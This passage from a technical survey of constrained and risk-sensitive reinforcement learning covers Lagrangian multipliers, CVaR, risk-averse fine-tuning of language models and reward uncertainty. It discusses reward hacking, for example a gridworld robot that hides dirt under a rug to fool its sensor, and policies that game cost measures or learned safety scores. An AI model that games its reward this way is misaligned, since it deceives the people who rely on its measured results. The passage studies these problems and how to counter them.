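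In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) use a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. They prove that this reaches a policy within the limit, provided that every policy that breaks the limit can be improved by a small change.

The adaptive multiplier was tested against fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots that had to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. With a tiny fixed weight, the half-cheetah robot earned a reward of 2,462 but used 40.8% torque. With a weight of 0.1, it used 13.9% torque but made no useful progress, earning −0.4. With the adaptive multiplier, it earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque. A weight of 0.1 was too strict for the half-cheetah but left a humanoid robot over the limit, at 28.5%. The adaptive multiplier came much closer to the limit than most fixed weights, but it finished slightly over in three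 of the six tasks, and the comparison included only three non-zero weights.

A slow multiplier can overshoot because it keeps rising until the policy returns within the limit. By then it may be high enough to make the policy far too cautious. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, the policy switched about 8,000 iterations after the multiplier had passed the value at which it should have switched. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier responds to the accumulated breach, and they add terms for the current breach and for how fast the cost is changing. These terms damp the oscillation, and the method achieved the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks.

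### Limits on more than the average

The 60/40 robot meets its limit on average, but on 60% of days it takes no care. A limit of "at most one breach a month" has a similar weakness if it applies only to the average. If breaches occur independently at a rate of one a month, about 26% of months will have two or more.

Stricter limits rule out more of these bad days but can lower the best achievable reward. A probabilistic limit caps the chance of a bad outcome, while a per-state limit has to hold in every situation. A worst-case limit has to hold under every plausible model, such as one in which route C's care score is 8 instead of 10.

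| Limit on care | Best plan | Average punctuality | Days with care below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 4 | A 60%, C 40% | 6 | 60% |
| Average of at least 4, even if C scores only 8 | A 50%, C 50% | 5 | 50% |
| Below 4 on at most 10% of days | A 10%, B 90% | 4.6 | 10% |
| At least 4 every day | B | 4 | 0% |

A plan that does better under one limit can still break another. The third plan has far fewer bad days than the first, but its average care is only 3.6, so it would break the first limit. Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated Mars rover with a probabilistic limit on crashes, in a world where the shortest path passes the most rocks. The rover learned safer paths as the limit became stricter. A designer can also limit CVaR, which the next section covers.

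### Limits on harmful answers

Safe RLHF, which Dai and others presented in 2024, applies the Lagrangian method to language models. One learned model scores how helpful an answer is, and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness while a multiplier keeps the average harm score below a threshold. Ramirez and colleagues point out that with a fixed penalty, a model that should never give unsafe answers may learn to give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness.

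A limit on average harm can also permit this. Suppose 99 harmless answers score −1 each and one dangerous answer scores 50. The average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* still described fixed weights as typical in 2026, so constraints have not replaced them. Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as an example of the Lagrangian method working at scale, but they say such methods can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add settings that developers have to tune for each new problem. Computing time is probably not the obstacle, since the multiplier added only 2% to 5% per run in their two small tests. They also warn that a model that stays within a limit on its training data may break it on new data, although a penalty has the same problem.

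### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A constraint can also target reward hacking directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot in a small grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering a patch raises the proxy reward as much as removing it. A robot trained on the sensor's count covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

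Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered patch and for any dirt still on board at the end. A robot trained with this cost covered no patches, delivered two of the four, and ended with the same sensor reading as before.

In this grid, a patch can disappear from the sensor's view in only three ways: the robot delivers it, covers it or keeps it on board. Over a whole run, therefore,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{patches delivered} + \text{cost}$$

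Because the proxy gain equals deliveries plus cost, a hard cap of $K$ on the cost would guarantee that deliveries are at most $K$ below the proxy gain in every run. Osei proves this but didn't test it, because the experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost and no cap. Subtracting that penalty from the proxy gain gives deliveries minus cost, so the robot's reward already contained the true objective, apart from discounting and some safe hints.

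It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because only the second robot learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. When an earlier version lost its demonstrations partway through training, its results fell back towards those of the original robot. The second robot covered nothing but still finished with a cost of 1. By Osei's formula, it must have kept one patch on board, although the paper reports that it had stopped doing so. All the training used a single layout.

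More importantly, Osei knew about both tricks when writing the cost. If the robot had discovered a third, such as blocking the sensor, the cost would not have counted it.

### Tests in place of a sum

Software developers often write a program's tests before the program itself. Yu, Wu and Ke apply this idea in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (AAAI 2026), replacing the weighted sum with two kinds of test. Pass-fail tests define the aim, and indicative tests give scores that guide learning. Both judge a whole run, which avoids the mistake that Booth and colleagues observed in people who scored each state separately.

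The algorithm compares pairs of runs and prefers the one that passes more tests. If both pass the same number, it compares them test by test, starting with the test that earlier runs failed most often. Next it compares the indicative scores, starting with those that have improved least. It learns a return function from these comparisons, splits the return into rewards for single steps, and trains the policy on those rewards.

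In one task, a simulated two-legged robot must run fast, stay upright and keep its body above a certain height. The benchmark's own reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, but a robot trained on it still ran too low. A robot trained with the test-driven method ran as fast and met both posture requirements, though all its measurements fluctuated more. Across the benchmark, the test-driven method did as well as or better than the hand-written rewards when used with the main learning algorithm. With a second algorithm, it did much worse on some tasks.

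Yu and colleagues built the tests from the parts of the benchmark's reward, so people had already decided what mattered. They prove that training moves closer to a policy that passes every test if the learned return is always higher for runs closer to passing. But the algorithm can't measure that closeness, and its ordering of tests is only a rule of thumb.

As with the earlier punctuality threshold, a small change in the tests can reverse the choice of delivery route. If punctuality and care must both reach 4 every day, only route B passes. If the designer raises both thresholds to 5, A and C each pass one test, B passes neither, and B ranks last.

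### Limits are proxies too

The main objection to constraints is that the cost still has to be measured, and a policy can game that measurement too. Roy and colleagues warn that poorly chosen cost functions can also lead to unforeseen behaviour. Under their own requirement to stay off lava 99% of the time, an agent can take a three-step shortcut across lava and still meet the limit by walking in circles for 297 steps, if delay barely reduces its reward. Likewise, if a limit on damaged parcels counts only complaints, a robot can meet it while handling parcels roughly for recipients who rarely complain.

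The multiplier can make this worse. It rises until the measured cost falls within the limit, so if real improvement is difficult, the incentive to lower the measured cost without lowering the real one keeps growing. But once the measured cost is within the limit, the policy gains nothing by lowering it further, whereas a term in a weighted sum keeps rewarding any trick that improves the score.

A limit also leaves no margin for error unless the designer adds one. The 60/40 robot averages a care score of exactly 4, so if the score overstates care by half a point, the true average is 3.5. The owner can guard against this by setting the limit at 4.5, which lowers the best average punctuality from 6 to 5.5.

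## How can a system be made to avoid rare bad outcomes?

A stricter limit guards against small errors in the score, but a system with a good average score can still have a few terrible days. To avoid them, the system has to maximise something other than its average score.

Suppose a system can take 5 points for certain or toss a coin for 11 points or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so a system that maximises expected return takes it. Someone who must avoid ending up with nothing would rather have the 5. A risk measure, which summarises a distribution of returns as one number, can express this preference by giving bad outcomes more weight than the average does. The designer has to change the objective because, in general, no Markovian reward encodes this kind of caution.

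### Three ways to measure risk

A simple approach subtracts a penalty for variance, which measures how widely returns spread around their mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \lambda\,\text{Var}(X)$$

Here $X$ is the return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gamble has a variance of 30.25, so the certain 5 scores higher if $\lambda$ is above about 0.017. But the penalty applies to returns above the mean as well as below it. An option that gives 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 9. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it scores 4.2, less than a certain 5, although it never returns less than 5.

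CVaR avoids this mistake by averaging only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It comes from finance, and banking regulators have adopted it as a standard, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. One way to write it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - X)_+\big]\right\}$$

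where $(\eta - X)_+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a target $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The best $\eta$ is the cutoff between the worst outcomes and the rest, called the value at risk.

The certain 5 has a higher CVaR over the worst half of outcomes than the gamble, whose worst half are all 0. The gamble would have the higher CVaR only if the owner averaged over more than the worst 11/12 of outcomes. CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes also equals the lowest average return possible if each outcome could be up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely as assumed. For the worst half, the 0 could be twice as likely as assumed, and therefore certain.

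A limit on CVaR can rule out rare bad outcomes that a limit on the average allows. In the previous section's example of 99 harmless answers and one dangerous one, the average harm score met a limit of zero. The CVaR over the most harmful 5% of those answers is their average score, 9.2, which exceeds that limit.

However, CVaR doesn't depend on outcomes above the cutoff. If the gamble gave 1,000 points instead of 11, its CVaR over the worst half would still be 0. Spectral risk measures, the subject of *Beyond CVaR* (2025), can put some weight on every outcome and more on worse ones.

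The entropic risk measure uses all the outcomes:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

The exponential grows quickly as the return falls, so the measure gives more weight to bad outcomes, and a larger $\beta$ increases that weight. For small $\beta$, the measure is close to the mean return minus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

| Measure | Certain 5 | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
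| Mean | 5 | 5.5 | Gamble |
| Mean minus 0.02 × variance | 5 | 4.9 | Certain 5 |
| CVaR over the worst half | 5 | 0 | Certain 5 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 0.01$ | 5 | 5.35 | Gamble |
| Entropic, $\beta = 0.1$ | 5 | 4.06 | Certain 5 |

The entropic measure's weakness is that $\beta$ has no obvious meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the gamble is worth 40.6 at $\beta = 0.01$, less than the certain 50, so the choice reverses. This may be sensible if the stakes have risen, but it also happens if only the units have changed.

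The measures also differ on extremely rare disasters. Suppose an option pays 5, except for a one-in-a-million chance of −200. CVaR over the worst 5% is 4.996, because the disaster makes up a tiny part of that 5%. The entropic measure with $\beta = 0.1$ gives about −62. A designer who is worried about such disasters may therefore find the usual CVaR levels too lenient, but the entropic value depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

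### A plan that the agent later abandons

When an agent makes several decisions, the best plan can depend on when it measures risk. For example, the agent might earn 0 or 6 points in the first step, with equal probability. After seeing the result, it chooses between a certain gain of 1 point and a coin toss that either adds 4 points or subtracts 1.

| Plan | Equally likely totals | CVaR of the total, worst half | CVaR applied at each step |
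|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 1 | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble only after a 0 | −1, 4, 7, 7 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Gamble only after a 6 | 1, 1, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gamble | −1, 4, 5, 10 | 1.5 | −1 |

Judged from the start, the best plans gamble after a 0. The runs that begin with a 0 are the worst half of all runs, and CVaR is the ordinary average over that half, so a gamble that averages 1.5 beats a certain 1.

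But suppose the 0 has happened and the agent calculates CVaR again, over the worst half of what can still happen. The gamble is now worth −1, so the agent takes the 1. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to different choices, which is called time inconsistency. An agent that keeps recalculating ends up with a CVaR of 1, when it could have had 1.5 by keeping to its plan.

A static risk measure applies to the total return, as judged from the start. A dynamic, or nested, measure applies at every step to the value of what follows, as in the table's last column. According to *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), dynamic measures are time-consistent and allow the step-by-step calculations that most reinforcement learning relies on, while static ones are often easier to interpret. For example, a transport company can make sense of the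 average of the worst 5% of journeys, but not of a nested version that takes the worst 5% again at every step.

Nesting also compounds pessimism at every step, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out. Suppose an agent tosses ten coins, each worth 0 or 1 point. The worst half of runs average about 3.8 points. Nesting gives a value of 0 because it averages the worst half of outcomes at each toss, yet a total of 0 occurs in only one run in 1,024.

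The entropic measure avoids the conflict when there is no discounting, because under exponential utility the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on earlier rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, the coin toss for +4 or −1 is worth about 1.19 after either first result, so the agent plans to gamble and later does so.

### Training on the worst runs

A direct way to improve CVaR is to train only on bad runs. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) analyse this method, which Tamar and others published in 2015, in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The software collects $N$ runs, finds the return $\hat{q}_\alpha$ that marks the worst fraction $\alpha$, and changes the policy in the direction

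$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[G_i \le \hat{q}_\alpha]\,(G_i - \hat{q}_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of run $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for runs at or below the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The final sum is the direction that would make the actions in run $i$ more likely. Since the bracket is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad runs less likely, and the worst runs have the strongest effect.

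This wastes most of the data. Researchers often set $\alpha$ between 1% and 5%, so at most 20 out of 400 runs affect the policy.

Training only on the worst runs to improve their average return, or CVaR, discards all the best runs, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. Their example is a maze with a target worth 16 points. Each step loses a point, up to a total of 32. A short route passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs, and the guard takes 32 points on average. The short route has a higher average return than the long route but a worse CVaR.

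The standard method never learned to take the long way round. Runs that took it did fairly well, so they were not among the worst 5%, which mostly met the guard or never reached the target. At one stage, 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard, and all of these had the same low return. When that happens, every run in the worst 5% has a return equal to the cutoff, so the bracket is zero. The indicator is zero for the better runs, so the whole formula is zero and learning stops.

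Greenberg and colleagues prove that this trap is very hard to escape. If the lowest fraction $b$ of returns are identical, with $b$ greater than $\alpha$, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$$

With 400 runs per update, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $b = 0.25$, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

The CeSoR method starts by training on all runs and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the policy can first learn how to succeed. It also samples dangerous conditions more often, such as busy hours for a self-driving car, and corrects for this oversampling. In a maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR method and reached both a higher CVaR (the average return over the worst runs) and a higher overall average return. In a sample drive, a car trained to maximize average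 return had an accident, the standard CVaR car stayed too far behind the car in front, and the CeSoR car kept a safe distance. But CeSoR requires the designer to have some control over the training conditions, which is easier in a simulator than on a live system.

Later methods address the same two problems in other ways. An agent often needs caution only in some states, such as near the guard, so *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, which lets the agent act normally elsewhere. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term that raises a chosen quantile of the returns, so that the good runs contribute too.

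### Holding on to a target

Bäuerle and Ott proposed another method in 2011, based on the formula for CVaR. For a fixed target $\eta$, the best policy has the smallest expected shortfall below $\eta$. The designer finds this policy for different targets and keeps the target that gives the highest value in the formula.

In the two-step case, a good target is 4. After a 0, the agent still needs 4 points. Taking the 1 leaves it 3 points short, while the coin toss leaves it either 0 or 5 short, an average of 2.5, so it chooses the coin toss. After a 6, neither choice can bring it below 4. An agent that keeps this target therefore follows the plan it made at the start.

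To do this, the agent needs its running total as part of the state, which usually makes the problem much larger because the total can take any value. Vamplew and Foale noticed that such an agent also has to keep receiving rewards after deployment. The shortfall is known only at the end of a run, so the learning signal is sparse. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that a recent distributional method has the same weakness.

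### A shortcut that can give the wrong answer

Many researchers therefore preferred a method that Chow and others published in 2015. It replaces the running total with a risk level between 0 and 1 that changes during the run. In the two-step case, the level starts at 0.5 and rises to 1 after a 0, because all those runs are in the worst half and only their average matters. Several papers claimed or assumed that this method finds the best policy if the software divides the risk levels finely enough.

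Hau and colleagues proved that it can fail no matter how fine the division is. In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 2 it always receives 10 points. In state 1 it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. The objective is CVaR over the worst half of outcomes.

If the agent takes the 0, it ends with 0 or 10, and the worst half of runs averages 0. If it gambles, it ends with −50 in 20% of runs, and the worst half averages −14. The best possible average for the worst half is therefore 0, but the method calculates 4.

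The error comes from the order of two steps. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the worst half that comes from state 1. For a fixed policy, CVaR is the lowest value over all possible $\zeta$:

$$\text{take the 0: } 10 - 10\zeta \qquad \text{gamble: } \max(10 - 60\zeta,\; 90\zeta - 50)$$

The correct calculation finds the lowest value for each policy, 0 and −14, and then picks the better policy. The shortcut picks the better action for each $\zeta$ and then finds the lowest value, which is 4, at $\zeta = 0.6$. In effect, this lets the agent choose its action after learning which runs will count as the worst half. The two actions tie at $\zeta = 0.6$, so the shortcut may also choose the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

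The shortcut still works for measuring the CVaR of a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues suspect this is why the mistake went unnoticed. The mistake had spread to applied work, including motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the running total aren't affected. A similar decomposition is correct for value at risk.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that a single policy of this kind cannot always work for every starting risk level. In its example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there.

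### Learning the whole distribution

Ordinary algorithms learn the average return that follows each action. Distributional reinforcement learning learns how likely each possible return is, written $Z(s, a)$, using the rule

$$Z(s, a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\,Z(s', a')$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. A network might predict quantiles, such as the 5th, 15th and 25th percentiles, and training adjusts them after each step to match the reward received plus the discounted quantiles for the next state. The agent can then choose the action with the highest CVaR instead of the highest mean. This looks like an easy way to avoid bad outcomes, because all runs help to train the network.

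Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy may not be the best under either version of CVaR. In the two-step case, an agent that chooses this way takes the 1 after a 0, so it misses the best static plan. It can also miss the best nested plan. Suppose an agent can either take 0.3 points for certain or toss two coins, each worth 0 or 1. The worst half of the two-coin totals averages 0.5, so the agent tosses the coins, even though their nested value is 0, which is less than the certain 0.3.

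Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional algorithms for CVaR have limitations similar to those of the policy-gradient method. An agent that avoids bad outcomes from the start may never learn that an action that looks risky is safe. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) addresses this by adding optimism to the learned distribution, so that the agent tries uncertain actions while it learns to be cautious.

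### The worst answers from language models

Researchers have begun to use CVaR to make language models give fewer of these rare, very harmful answers. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had already learned from good examples. They first trained it on all its answers, then gradually limited training to the lowest-scoring ones.

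In one test, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary training on the same reward and −0.44 after risk-averse training. Scores for avoiding toxic text also rose, from 1.69 to 2.06 on one data set and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text. The sentiment gain is uncertain because scores varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51.

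This method ranks answers to different prompts together, so it mostly selects difficult prompts, but a model may also give one terrible answer to an easy prompt. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measure CVaR over many answers to each prompt. They also train a single model that takes the risk level $\alpha$ as an input, so a developer can make it more cautious for medical advice than for creative writing.

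The table compares it with models trained for a single risk level. All of them are versions of a language model with 70 million parameters. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Safety, worst 20% of answers | Safety, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
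| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable risk level | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On safety, the model trained on the worst 10% of answers also did better over the worst 80%, so training for the worst 10% had no visible drawback. On the film reviews, there was a trade-off. The model trained on the worst 90% beat the one trained on the worst 10% over the worst 80% of answers, but the worst 20% of its answers scored lower than before training. The review scores have standard deviations of about 0.25 across five training runs, so that drop may be partly chance.

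The adjustable model needed only 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a model for a single risk level. Stating the risk level in the prompt of an untrained model worked much worse. Liu and colleagues warn that users could lower the model's caution, and recommend restricting the range of risk levels in sensitive uses.

There is no generally accepted way for a developer to choose $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues report that people usually follow a regulation or try several values, often between 1% and 10% in energy applications. Another approach is to infer $\alpha$ from behaviour, as Gagne and Dayan (2021) did in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* by fitting a CVaR model to people's choices in a two-step laboratory task. They found substantial risk aversion that people's tendency to repeat their choices had hidden.

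Estimates also become less reliable as $\alpha$ shrinks. The worst 1% of 1,000 answers is only ten. If a disaster happens on average once in 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 runs won't include it.

### When only the best attempt matters

Sometimes a failed attempt does almost no harm. If a program can check proofs, a model can write a hundred and keep the one that works. The aim is then a high pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Ordinary training often raises single-attempt accuracy by making the model repeat a few familiar solutions, which can leave pass@k unchanged or lower it.

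Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, therefore reverse the sign in the entropic measure:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

With a small positive $\beta$ this is close to the average reward, and with a large one it approaches the maximum. For training, each answer's advantage becomes

$$A(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]} - 1\right)$$

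If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage rises from 0.94 under the ordinary average to about 2.9 at $\beta = 4$. If eight are correct, the advantage of each falls from 0.5 to 0.24. Training at $\beta = 4$ therefore concentrates on rare correct answers to difficult problems.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on a problem with 100 possible actions. The best action was worth 1, but the policy began near an action worth 0.6. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with $\beta$ of at least 4 reached 1. They also prove that one step of ordinary training can make the best action less likely, but that a large enough $\beta$ always makes it more likely. Beyond some point, a larger $\beta$ only slows learning. Across six mathematics benchmarks and five language models, they report that pass@k consistently improved and that single-attempt accuracy improved or stayed the same.

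*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies the same objective to open-ended problems, where only the best solution counts. It keeps training the model on the problem the model is trying to solve, and sets $\beta$ separately for each starting point. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), the software chooses $\beta$ so that the weights on a group of attempts have a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ from equal weights. Ignoring half the attempts and weighting the rest equally would give the same divergence.

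*CURIO* (2026) points out that strongly favouring high rewards can also concentrate the policy around whatever already works. It adds a reward for curiosity, and on two mathematical problems it produced more varied programs than training on the task reward alone.

*RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective also increases the range of problems language models can solve. The two findings may be compatible, because both objectives could move training towards difficult problems. Seeking risk within one problem gives more weight to rare successes, while avoiding risk across a set of problems gives more weight to those the model usually fails.

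### Harm that the reward leaves out

Every risk measure in this section is calculated from the proxy return, so two policies with the same distribution of proxy returns get the same CVaR, variance penalty and entropic value, even if they behave differently. In the BIRD benchmark, for example, the robot arm that pressed far too hard on a patient still scored well. If the reward leaves out force, runs like that are not in the worst 5% of returns, and lowering $\alpha$ won't move them into the tail.

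Chaudhary and colleagues' film reviews show a milder case. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued that the acting was fantastic and that it would watch the film over and over. Its answer scored 0.69 for sentiment, against −1.50 for the ordinary model's, so it avoided a very bad outcome as measured by the reward, but the resulting review makes little sense. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that their safety scores come from learned models, which training can exploit, and that they didn't ask people to judge the answers.

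If the reward ranks outcomes wrongly, a more risk-averse objective can favour the worse outcome. The CARLA driving reward, for example, gives more points for crashing halfway than for staying parked. A policy that crashes halfway on every trip therefore has a higher CVaR, at any risk level, than one that stays parked.

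## How should a system act when its reward may be wrong?

A system could treat a reward like CARLA's as a possibly mistaken account of what people want, and act carefully where a mistake is likely.

Uncertainty about the reward is different from the uncertainty about outcomes in the previous section. A robot that tosses a coin for 11 points or nothing can't predict the result, but the value of each result is known. A robot in front of an unfamiliar surface may be able to predict exactly where it will end up and still be unable to tell whether people would want it there. More experience doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the proxy reward gives the same number however often the robot crosses. Good and bad luck roughly balance over many coin tosses, but if crossing the surface does damage, it does damage on every trip, so the errors don't cancel out.

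### A shortcut across unknown ground

Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot 3 points but crosses terrain that wasn't in its training. Based on that training, crossing the terrain is equally likely to be worth 2, 0 or −5 points.

| Value of the terrain | Shortcut | Long way | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Shortcut |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | Long way |
| Average | 2 | 0 | Shortcut |
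| Worst case | −2 | 0 | Long way |

The terrain is worth −1 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses it, expecting 3 − 1 = 2 points. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long way, because crossing could leave it with 3 − 5 = −2. The first robot would also cross if it were certain that the terrain was worth −1, so its uncertainty has no effect on its route.

### Reading a reward as evidence

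The robot needs some way to arrive at those three values. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the reward the designer wrote and treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava.

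The method works as follows:

1. Write the reward of a route as a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ might count the steps on each kind of terrain. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde{w}$, and the weights she really wants are $w^*$.
2. Work out how a robot with Alice's reward would behave on the training map, and record its average feature counts, $\tilde{\phi}$.
3. Assume that Alice was more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants on that map:

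$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

4. Use Bayes' rule to turn this around and find how probable each set of true weights is:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, $P(w)$ is how plausible the weights were before she wrote anything, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

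The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes, and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. If the robot started out treating 2, 0 and −5 as equally likely weights for lava, it still does after seeing Alice's reward. This holds even if she gave lava a weight of 0, because she would have seen the same behavior in training with any other number.

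Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every alternative reward. The researchers either sample some alternatives or pretend that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour and infer a reward from them.

The robot then plans for the worst of several sampled rewards. These rewards need a common zero point. If one of them scored every route 10 points lower than the others, it would always be the worst case and the rest would have no influence, even though subtracting 10 from every score changes no preference. The average behaviour on the training map worked best of the zero points the researchers tried. Taking the worst reward separately at each step also helped, because there may be no single sampled reward that gives every kind of terrain a low score.

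Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world whose test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for each terrain, whereas a robot that took the reward literally could drive straight through it. In another version, one sensor read lava as grass and a second read it as the target. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't determine which one Alice's reward should depend on, and it went to a target that both recognised.

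The researchers then replaced the terrain labels with 50 numeric readings per square. The robot did about as well as before when its reward was fitted directly to these readings, but every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

### Asking the designer again

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to using uncertainty about the reward well.

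In the shortcut example, a robot that could learn the terrain's value by asking first would cross in two cases out of three and average $(5 + 3 + 0)/3 \approx 2.67$ points, compared with 2 for crossing without asking. A gain of 0.67 points may not justify interrupting someone for one trip, but the same answer is worth 67 points if the robot makes the trip 100 times.

Later researchers developed several ways to ask designers what reward they intend. In 2018 Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let designers write a separate reward for each environment, and inferred one common reward from all of them. In their user studies, this was faster and easier than tuning a single reward for all the environments at once, and it gave better results. Mindermann and others, also in 2018, had designers choose between rewards, using software to pick the comparisons that should reveal most about the true one.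 In 2021 He and Dragan used software to choose the environments instead, looking for edge cases in which the current reward might lead to bad behaviour. For the delivery robot, that could be a map on which every quick route crosses the unknown terrain, so the designer has to decide what reward crossing it should get. The software can find such a map only if the simulator already includes that terrain.

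### Staying close to an accepted policy

Designers who can't list the plausible rewards may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as an older controller or a language model before reinforcement learning. They can use it as a reference policy, $\pi_0$, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Developers of language models usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

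where $U$ is the proxy reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the model among answers that the proxy scores fairly accurately, and so avoid over-optimisation.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting KL divergence from the reference policy can fail completely when proxy rewards under that policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$ as $x$ grows. Some policy then has both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

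Suppose a model answers as before, except that in a small fraction of cases, $10/t$, it gives an answer that scores above $t$. This adds at least 10 points to its average reward. The resulting KL divergence from the original model depends on how rare such answers were before the change.

| Score $t$ | Share of answers | KL if $P(U>t) = 1/t^2$ | KL if $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
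| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

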